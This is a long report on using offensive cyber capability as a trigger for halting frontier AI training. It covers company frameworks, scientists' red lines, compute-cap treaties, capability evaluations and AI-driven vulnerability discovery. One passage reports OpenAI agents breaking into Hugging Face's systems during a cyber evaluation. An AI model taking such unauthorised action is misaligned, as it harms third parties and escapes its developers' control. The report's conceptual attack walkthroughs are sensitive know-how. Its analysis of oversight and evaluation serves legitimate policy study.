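# Offensive cyber capability as a trigger for halting frontier AI training

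## How a cyber trigger for halting training works

A cyber trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to stop training once a model reaches a stated level of offensive cyber capability. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, turn them into working attacks and carry out those attacks. The rule applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some companies have written such rules for themselves, and scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed others as treaties or laws.

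A cyber trigger for halting training is a kind of if-then commitment. A developer names in advance a capability that it would not know how to handle safely, and commits to specific protections if tests find that capability. Christopher Painter describes the core of the policy in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). A developer that is not ready to apply the protections halts further development until it is, so the halt is a fallback used only when the protections are late. Painter is policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He says part of the appeal is that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off have no reason to object, since the rule will never require anything if they are correct.

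There is now a real example of such a rule. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in the company's rules. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer.

### An attack, step by step

Suppose a ferry company's ticket website asks passengers to upload a photo of their passport, but the programmer who wrote the upload page forgot to make it check that the file is a picture. That mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use. To use it, the attacker needs an exploit, which here would be a small program disguised as a photo and built so that the web server runs it and gives the attacker control.

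The flaw is a zero-day if the maker of the booking software doesn't know about it. No fix exists, so every ferry company that bought the software is exposed. Once the maker learns of the flaw and issues a fix (a patch), the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but customers who haven't installed the patch are still open to attack.

A hardened target would be a ferry company that installs patches promptly, confines the upload page to a sealed-off part of the server, requires a second proof of identity when staff log in, and pays someone to watch for odd behaviour. A single exploit may not be enough against that company, and the attacker may have to chain several together, one to get in and another to break out of the sealed-off part.

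An attacker who controls a web server usually wants something further, such as the passport scans or the ability to freeze ticket sales and demand a ransom. Security professionals call the steps toward that goal a kill chain. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning which software the company runs and who works there. The disguised photo gives him initial access. He then turns the web server's limited account into an administrator's account (privilege escalation), moves to the machine that holds passenger records (lateral movement), and copies the records without setting off an alarm. An end-to-end attack covers the whole sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises its members to look for the bottlenecks in this chain, the steps where an attacker would get stuck without help. A model that writes excellent phishing emails is little help to a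 criminal who already writes good ones but cannot get past the web server.

### Where a halt can fall

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict missing pieces of a very large body of text and code, and each wrong prediction changes the weights slightly. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

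Later stages are called post-training, and the important one for cyber capability is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. In programming and security tasks, the model runs commands, opens files and sometimes uses a network. It normally does this inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the effects from spreading.

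The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, AI improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A rule that stopped only large pretraining runs would therefore still allow the methods behind much recent progress. Even if a rule stopped all training, finished models could do more if users gave them better tools or more time to work on a problem.

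Once a model is trained, the developer's own staff use it for practical work, and then the developer releases it to outside customers. OpenAI described its process similarly in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), with research, internal and external stages and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A halt stops training or further development. A developer that delays a release, or restricts access to a model's cyber capabilities to vetted users, usually defenders, can still keep training.

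One reason to apply the rule before anyone outside the company can use the model is that the model could be stolen. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Painter noted that a thief can train the refusals away. He also reported some debate about whether a company can keep a determined state out at all. A halt prevents the developer from producing a model more worth stealing, but it does not protect weights that already exist, so a rule aimed at theft also needs security requirements.

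The other reason is that a model can attack real systems while its developer is still training or testing it. Reinforcement learning gives a capable model tools and sometimes a route to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, with no malicious customer involved. OpenAI now counts unauthorised action by the model itself as a separate path to harm that exists during internal development as much as after release.

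### The six parts of a trigger

A cyber trigger that someone could actually apply has to settle six things:

1. the capability it describes;
2. the test that detects that capability;
3. the baseline, meaning the existing tools and skills against which to measure what the model adds;
4. who decides that the model has crossed the line;
5. what must stop;
6. what allows work to resume.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, covers all six in some form, so it is a convenient example. It is also vague on several points that could decide the outcome.

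**The capability.** Three candidates recur in the proposals.

Novice uplift is the extra damage an unskilled attacker can do with a model's help. For example, a teenager who cannot program might, with a model's coaching, lock up a ferry company's ticketing system and collect a ransom. The flaw he exploits may be years old, but he could not have exploited it without the model.

Expert-level discovery means finding and exploiting the kind of zero-days that skilled researchers find. For example, someone gives a model the code of a widely used web browser, and the model returns a working exploit for a previously unreported flaw. A person may still choose the target and carry out the rest of the attack.

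An autonomous attack is one that a model plans and executes end to end from a high-level goal, without human direction. For example, an operator might tell the model to get a ferry company's passenger records and give no further instructions. The model might do the whole job with stolen passwords, without exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds and found that they converge on uplift for non-experts and on autonomous attack, and that nearly every company also treats zero-day discovery as a major marker. A model may meet any one of these without meeting the others. The wording varies widely between companies. Microsoft's top level includes meaningful help to a low-skilled actor in exploiting major vulnerabilities. Meta has one threshold for the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network and another for the automated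 discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days. Amazon's threshold covers a model that a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, could use to find valuable new flaws.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human guidance, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The threshold does not cover uplift to novices. It also leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members have limited consensus on what counts as security best practice, and that each developer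 must use its own judgement to interpret words like "significant".

Each candidate trigger needs a different test. To measure novice uplift, researchers can run a controlled trial that compares people attempting an attack with the model to people attempting it with a search engine. To measure discovery, they can use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text, or they can have experts use it to look for vulnerabilities in real software. To measure autonomous attack, they need a cyber range, a simulated network, such as a replica of the ferry company's, where attacks can run without touching real systems.

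All of these tests have known weaknesses. The solutions to some capture-the-flag puzzles are on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. Cyber ranges often have no defenders, which makes attacks easier. Tests can also underestimate a model. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, gives them the best tools available, and still treats the results as a lower bound on real-world capability, because someone may find a better way to elicit it. The Frontier Model Forum considers no single test sufficient, and the field has not worked out which combination would be.

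To show that its model is below the trigger threshold, a company also needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2025 Painter was warning that such tasks were becoming harder to devise. A test run only before release comes too late to halt the training that produced the model. OpenAI's framework provides for testing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through development, but only if the company's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

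Criminals had capable hacking tools long before language models existed, so a model that merely matches those tools adds little. Painter reported that companies often ask whether an evaluation shows more than someone could already do with a Google search. OpenAI tracks a risk only if nobody could cause the harm with existing tools, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example, but its Critical cyber threshold doesn't specify a baseline. A model's contribution grows with every generation if it is compared with the tools of 2021, but if it is compared with whatever is on the market this year, including last year's AI models, the contribution may never look large and the trigger may never fire.

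At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Everyone involved belongs to the company that would bear the cost of a halt. The company can also change the rule. In August 2026, while Astra's rating was still undecided, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A law or treaty would give the decision to someone outside the company, who would need access to the model and the skill to test it.

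**What must stop.** For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The phrase could cover only the model that crossed the threshold or also its successors. It could cover only reinforcement learning or also the evaluations the company needs to find out how dangerous the model is. In practice, a halt can be selective. During its 2026 pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller-scale training continued, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

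**What allows work to resume.** Read literally, that halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which only requires writing a standard. Another passage in the same document is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever the release plans. Painter's version of the commitment is stricter in the same way, since the protections must be prepared and implemented before work continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives a fuller but still partial answer. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation is modelled on the safety case, a written argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, which is used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases of that rigour as an aspiration.

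Competition can also loosen the conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the change adds no meaningful risk overall, and stays more protective than the other developer. Painter recalled that early drafts of these policies contained a broader exception. A developer could continue past its red line if it believed that the danger from AI was already intolerable and that holding back would be worse than continuing, as long as it told the authorities and argued for government intervention.

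## Scientists' red lines and draft treaties

Companies can rewrite the cyber triggers they set for themselves. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have proposed limits that would bind every developer. An early set came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West, after its session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. One of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

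The signatories include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. FAR.AI is a research organisation whose Safe AI Forum project co-hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers report no other response from the officials, and no government signed anything.

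The signatories want governments to start immediately with a domestic register of AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that regulators can see the most advanced systems in their territory and keep dangerous ones from spreading. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a global standard. Developers would have to show by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross a red line. The text does not use the word "halt", but the signatories intend the market rule to prevent both the development and deployment of systems that breach a red line, which for a model still in training would mean halting the training.

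### Taking the Beijing clause apart

Suppose a criminal gang locks the ticketing system of the ferry company whose upload page is faulty, and demands a ransom. It is the busiest weekend of August, and lost sales and repairs cost the company $3 million. Whether the model involved breaches the Beijing clause depends on three pieces of wording.

The Beijing clause covers what an AI system is "able to" do, so it can apply before any real attack. Suppose a developer runs its new model on a cyber range that copies a ferry company's network, and the model locks up the copy. A rule against carrying out attacks would not apply, since nobody has lost money, but the Beijing clause already does because the model has the ability. The World Economic Forum (2025) sorts red lines into unacceptable uses, which constrain people, and unacceptable behaviours, which constrain AI systems. The cyber clause doesn't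 fit neatly into either category, because a model can have an ability without using it.

The clause could trigger a halt to training because it covers what a model is able to do. A developer can meet a rule about uses by training the model to refuse or by vetting customers, but neither removes the ability, and a thief who steals the weights can undo the refusals. Read literally, the clause requires a developer to avoid creating the ability or to remove it. A developer would probably argue that a model with strong safeguards is no longer "able to" attack anyone. The statement doesn't settle which reading is correct.

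Read literally, the cyber clause also covers a security firm whose model attacks a client's network with permission, and an intelligence service that builds the same tool for espionage. The statement's self-replication clause exempts systems that act with explicit human approval and assistance, but the cyber clause has no such exception. Adding one would start a new dispute over what counts as approval, because the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear even for the self-replication clause, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out.

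The clause applies only to attacks that a model carries out "autonomously". A gang could use a model in different ways to attack a ferry company and cause the same $3 million loss. If the gang leader types in the company's name and the model does everything else, the model has plainly shown the forbidden ability. If he asks it for help at each stage and runs the commands himself, the attack doesn't show that the model has this ability, and someone would have to test separately whether it could have done the job alone. The leader might also approve every step with a click, or buy one stolen password and leave the rest to the model. These cases are harder to classify because the clause sets no limit on how much a human may contribute before an attack stops being autonomous.

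Unlike their red line on cyberattacks, the signatories' red line on weapons of mass destruction concerns help to humans. Under it, no AI system should substantially increase people's ability to design such weapons. FAR.AI's summary of the meeting blurs this difference by describing the cyber line as covering systems that "enable" cyberattacks. A regulator using the summary would apply the cyber line to a system that coaches a gang through an attack, but one using the statement might not.

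"Serious financial losses" is the vaguest part of the clause. A loss of three million dollars could ruin a small ferry company but would hardly matter to a large bank. A model that can take only $4,000 from a bakery could take $4 million by attacking a thousand bakeries, and the clause doesn't specify whether to count losses per attack or in total. The loss also depends on the victim's preparation. If the ferry company keeps good backups, it can recover quickly and the same attack might cost it only $50,000. A tester can watch a model lock up a simulated network, but has to estimate what the attack would have cost on a real one. "Equivalent harm" at least extends the clause to attacks whose main harm isn't financial, such as one that shuts down a hospital.

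The scientists knew the red lines were unfinished. They called for methods to turn them into working tests before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

### From development to release

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a broader appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Bengio, Hinton and Yao, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It leaves the choice of lines to them and contains no cyber condition.

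The examples are on the campaign's website, with a notice that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. The cyber example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can attack computer systems and disrupt critical infrastructure. In its 2026 version the website lists three things that this covers at a minimum:

- mass social engineering, meaning attacks that trick people into giving up their passwords, when a novice can carry them out with AI help;
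- autonomous attacks, through the full kill chain, on hardened critical infrastructure;
- finding and exploiting zero-days at a pace that systematically outruns the defenders' patching.

The list is much closer than the Beijing clause to something a tester could use. It covers help to novices, which the clause excludes by using the word "autonomously". The item on zero-days also sets its threshold by comparing the attacker's speed with the speed at which defenders issue and install fixes. If AI speeds up patching as much as attacks, a model could become far better at finding flaws without crossing that threshold.

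But the example prohibits only uncontrolled release. The developer whose model locked up a copy of the ferry company's network could keep training it and could give the finished model to vetted security firms. Publishing the weights would breach the rule if the model could disrupt systems more critical than ferry ticketing. The campaigners' examples on self-replication and on systems that nobody can switch off are stricter, because they prohibit development. A rule about release also would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

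In the Call, the campaign asks for an agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026, but the next steps listed on its website are less ambitious. By that date, states would either start a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a ministerial statement launching them. Work in the meantime has been about definitions. One half-day of closed sessions dealt with how to set measurable and enforceable thresholds, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

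IDAIS returned to cyberattacks at its fifth meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, where Bengio and Yao again took part. In their statement, reproduced in English in Tsinghua University's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026, in Chinese), the scientists express far more alarm than in the Beijing statement but call for less. They believe that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year. They write that frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage is now likely.

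The scientists propose that governments and developers agree on cyber capability thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and a delay in release, and write these into a legal compact. Developers would give vetted defenders early access so that they could fix flaws first, and would check the identity of anyone using the most capable models. The delays could be temporary. The scientists consider them especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled afterwards. A capability threshold is hard to use as a trigger for testing, because somebody has to test the model to learn whether it has reached the threshold. A working version would need an easier first check, such as the amount of computation used in training.

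The London statement doesn't retract the Beijing clause. The meeting was about attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and restricting access is a natural response to those. Still, someone who signed both has gone from saying that no system should have the ability to asking who gets to use it first. If the scientists' description of frontier systems is accurate, those systems are at or near the Beijing red line, and a rule against creating the ability does little about models that already have it.

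### Counting computation instead

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would avoid capability tests altogether and limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one basic calculation on decimal numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China set the limit. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods.

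The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers had already passed the upper limit when the draft appeared. By the paper's estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its R1 model. Existing models would stay in use, but nobody could train another on that scale during the halt, which could last for decades. To make cheating hard, the coalition would track AI chips and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

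In the paper, Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks among the harms that a halt would reduce, and they expect a period when AI systems can attack critical infrastructure that nobody has yet hardened. They don't make any cyber capability the condition for halting, because they don't think anyone can predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Nobody knows how much training produces one, so they set a low limit on training because setting it too high could be catastrophic.

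They also want training to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments must control how people run it as well as limit training, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. A test on a cyber range cannot give advance warning because it detects an ability the model already has.

Rival states could also verify a limit on computation more easily than a limit on capability, because a training run needs thousands of expensive chips from a handful of suppliers, and inspectors can count chips. A capability rule would require American and Chinese officials to test how well each other's models break into networks. Either side seems unlikely to agree to that, particularly if its security services use the same models.

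The weakness of FLOP limits is that computation is only a proxy for danger, and the number chosen is largely guesswork. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared earlier proposals and found limits ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any of these limits would restrict a large model with no hacking ability, but might not restrict a small one built to find software flaws.

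The computation needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> after four years, and would drop below the monitoring limit a few months later. A single invention can bring a reduction that would otherwise take years. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the required computation by an estimated factor of 7.2.

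This is why the draft also bans some AI research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They also acknowledge that a limit on training doesn't count the extra computation newer models do when someone uses them. They think the draft would work if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate while governments wait. Some of this deterioration seems to have happened. OpenAI has announced that Astra reached the company's Critical cyber threshold, and an agreement that left existing models in use would now leave Astra in use too.

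Unlike the if-then commitments that Painter thought sceptics could accept, the MIRI draft requires every party to give something up from the first day, so it can only attract governments that already believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in 2025. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

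### Letting evaluators stop a run

Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches in their Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A developer whose training run exceeds a limit on computation may continue only under audit. The auditors examine the model, the developer's information security and the way the company is run. They belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and can pause development if they find the risks unacceptable. The list of dangerous capabilities that the paper draws on for such evaluations includes cyber-offence.

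This approach depends heavily on the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge have serious limits. Small changes in how a tester phrases a task can change the score significantly. The UK's AI Security Institute has itself said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Righetti, a researcher cited in the paper, argues that failing a dangerous-capability test is more informative than passing one. A model that cannot solve simple hacking puzzles is probably no danger to the ferry company, but one that solves them all may still get stuck halfway through a real network. To justify something as costly as a pause, Righetti wants tests that would convince a policymaker outright, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such tests are easier to run for cyber than for biology, because a model can carry an attack on a simulated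 company through to the ransom note without hurting anyone, while volunteers cannot safely be allowed to finish a bioweapon.

The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of any threshold, because the tests are so immature that the evidence will often be unclear. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous, which would allow training to continue in unclear cases. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed one of the treaties in the comparison, want developers to prove safety, as the Beijing signatories did. Under that rule, training would stop until the developer had better evidence.

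Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposes six "tripwires", or capabilities that set off an if-then commitment. Two of the six are about cyber. One is the ability to dramatically improve the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme, and the other is the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities. Karnofsky's fallback is a delay to "deployment and/or development", which need not mean halting training.

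Karnofsky also writes that a tripwire should correspond to a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a non-trivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. It would take more than 3,000 attacks like the one on the ferry company to reach the lower figure. He adds that the ability may not warrant a tripwire if early attacks would push companies to invest in defences that keep the total damage down.

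Neither of Karnofsky's cyber tripwires requires autonomy, so they can produce the opposite result to the Beijing clause. A model that can lock small companies out of their systems entirely by itself, but cannot get past a competent security team, arguably breaches the Beijing clause while falling far short of either tripwire. A model that needs constant direction, but lets a mid-sized country's hackers do ten times as much, would trigger a tripwire without breaching the clause.

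Karnofsky calls his list a sketch and leaves enforcement aside. To make the tripwires testable, he suggests pairing each with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. If a model passes, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous ability, because no better test is available. For the tripwire on vulnerabilities, "dramatically" still has to be defined numerically. To measure a speed-up, an evaluator also has to know how fast people and existing software find such flaws without the model.

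## Automated bug-finding tools as the baseline

Security researchers used automated tools to find flaws long before language models could read code. One of their main tools is the fuzzer, which feeds a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and saves the ones that make it crash. Crashes interest attackers because many come from memory errors, where the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access. An attacker who can choose what gets written there can sometimes take over the program.

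### Fuzzers, exploit frameworks and the first machine contest

Suppose the ferry company's server runs a small program that shrinks passport photos. To fuzz it, an engineer writes a harness, a few lines of code that pass each test input to the program, and supplies some ordinary photos to start from. A coverage-guided fuzzer then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a photo from its collection and changes it at random, for example by flipping some bits or deleting a chunk.
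2. It runs the program on the altered photo, while markers added to the program record which parts of the code ran.
3. If the photo reached code that no earlier photo had reached, it joins the collection.
4. If the program crashed or hung, the fuzzer saves the photo for someone to examine.

The method works because the fuzzer builds on photos that reach new code. If a flaw lies behind a check on the photo's width and another on its colours, random bytes will almost never pass both. But the fuzzer keeps a photo that passes the width check and makes further changes to it. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer Michał Zalewski released in 2013, has found hundreds of significant bugs in major free software, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects.

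Fuzzers test only the code that the harness reaches. They also get stuck when many parts of an input must be correct at the same time, as in a compressed file or a database query.

An exploit framework automates a later stage of the attack. Metasploit, the best known, is a library of exploits for known vulnerabilities. The user picks the exploit that matches the victim's software, enters the victim's address, chooses the code to run after the break-in, and launches the attack. Other modules collect passwords or use the first machine to reach the next. In 2021, a teenager with Metasploit could already break into a ferry company that hadn't installed security patches. But he had to choose each step himself, and Metasploit had no exploits for undiscovered flaws.

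DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in August 2016. Machines had to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. They combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would send the program down a chosen path. According to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), the machines exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs. The programs were also simplified and ran on what *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system in DARPA's next contest, calls a contrived computer architecture. So autonomous exploitation existed well before 2021, but nobody had shown that it worked on a wide range of real software.

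### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software and encouraged teams to use language models. The semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. The competing systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 of them, and found one real bug in the database engine SQLite, according to DARPA (2024).

DARPA announced the results of the final a year later. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the competition. The systems ran for about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The scored part had 48 challenges built from 24 projects, including the network analyser Wireshark and a library that reads PDF files. Systems had to search the whole code base in 16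 challenges and examine a particular change to the code in the other 32.

The organisers put 63 flaws in this code. They made most of these by hand, based on old bugs, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. A team earned up to two points for proving a flaw and up to six for patching it, with fewer points for late or inaccurate work. A proof was an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. Teams did not have to turn a crash into control of a machine, so the contest tested only the discovery half of what this report calls expert-level discovery, not the exploit. The organisers also supplied the harnesses and did not score five challenges that lacked them.

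The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%, up from 37% in the semifinal) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA first gave the total as 70 planted flaws and later corrected it. The systems also found 18 real flaws, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

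DARPA's widely quoted cost of about $152 per task may leave out cloud computing. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* describes the figure as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings. It also gives a total bill of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. At $152 each, the total bill would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the submission figures in Zhang and colleagues add up to only 590, including incorrect ones. The language-model bill alone would pay for about 540, which is close to the 590 submitted.

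The cost per flaw is easier to interpret. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $103,300 and submitted 43 correct proofs, or about $2,400 each. That figure includes the cost of its patches but not the two years its engineers spent building the system.

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, also tried to work out how much the language models had contributed. They ran ordinary fuzzing against the planted flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours on each relevant harness, and repeated this three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

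The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit these largely to language models, because models were most teams' main addition to basic fuzzing. This is an inference, since nobody reran the systems without the models, but the types of flaw support it. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that pointed to a code change, which a model can read and a fuzzer can't. Others needed an input that was correctly compressed or encoded. The models still failed when building the input took several steps of encryption.

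Some systems relied heavily on older tools. The team 42-b3yond-6ug built its search around fuzzing, used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs, and spent $1,100 on them. It earned more points for proving flaws than any team except Team Atlanta. Theori, which came third overall, took the opposite approach. Its representative Tyler Nighswander said the system would still work without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The two teams' scores don't show which approach is better, because Theori's system largely stopped scoring partway through the competition, probably after Wireshark filled its disks.

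Patching depended much more clearly on language models, since a fuzzer can find a crash but can't write a fix. The patches were not always good. Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents and had experts review the patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of those from one agent and 46% of those from the other.

### Zero-days found with AI in 2024 and 2025

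Three of the best-known discoveries of this period involved much more human help than the DARPA final allowed.

Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2024), described what it believed was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project with Google DeepMind and ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It found the flaw in SQLite, where -1 in a certain field has a special meaning. One function treated the value as an ordinary column number and wrote outside its allocated memory.

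The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, threw out the trivial ones, and asked the agent to check each remaining change for related problems that the developers might have missed. This is much easier than an open-ended search, because the agent starts with a specific lead. The agent did the rest of the investigation. When its first test failed because a component was missing, it rewrote the test around another component and eventually produced a one-line query that crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

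In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, this time in released versions, before attackers could exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan, describes finding a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. (CVE numbers identify publicly listed vulnerabilities.) Heelan had already found a similar flaw by hand in the kernel's network file-sharing code, and wanted to see whether OpenAI's model o3 could find that one too. He chose which code to show o3, told it what kind of flaw to look for, and ran the same request 100 times. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs.

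Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw only once. But one of the other reports described a flaw he hadn't known about. If two connections share a login session and one logs off, the server can erase the user's record while the other connection is still using it. Heelan had to pick this report out from the rest, and he puts the ratio of useful reports to noise at roughly 1 to 50. The model had no tools and worked only by reading the code. Its report also made him realise that his own proposed fix for the earlier flaw was inadequate.

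XBOW, which sells an AI system for testing websites, entered its system in bug bounties on HackerOne, in which companies invite outsiders to attack their live systems and report flaws, usually for a reward. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports that the system reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard with nearly 1,060 submissions. The company says the system made all the findings automatically. Its staff helped work out which targets were in scope, and they reviewed every report before submitting it because HackerOne requires this for automated tools.

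XBOW's own figures contradict its claim that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid reports, together about 41% of all submissions. Another 208 duplicated earlier reports, 209 were merely informative and 36 did not apply. That is still a strong record against live systems whose code XBOW couldn't see, and it included a new flaw in a corporate VPN product from Palo Alto Networks.

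The system also relied on checks outside the language model. If it claimed it could run its own code on a web page, for example, an automated browser visited the page to see whether the code ran. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt credits the company's success to such checks and warns against trusting a language model's claim to have found a vulnerability, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

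### Are models repackaging older tools?

A sceptic could conclude from this record that language models mostly offer what security professionals already had. Ordinary fuzzing found more than half of DARPA's planted flaws. XBOW looked for many kinds of website flaw that automated scanners have targeted for years, and it used ordinary programs to confirm its findings. Even Google Project Zero wrote in 2024 that a fuzzer built for its target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep.

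The usual reply is that the models found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. This is true of the SQLite flaw from 2024, but much of that fuzzing could never have found it, partly because one of the existing harnesses left out the faulty component and another contained an older version without the bug. Google Project Zero then ran AFL with a suitable setup for 150 hours of processor time and still didn't find the flaw. That is better evidence, although 150 hours is less than half a day on a 16-core machine, and the researchers acknowledge that AFL isn't well suited to database queries.

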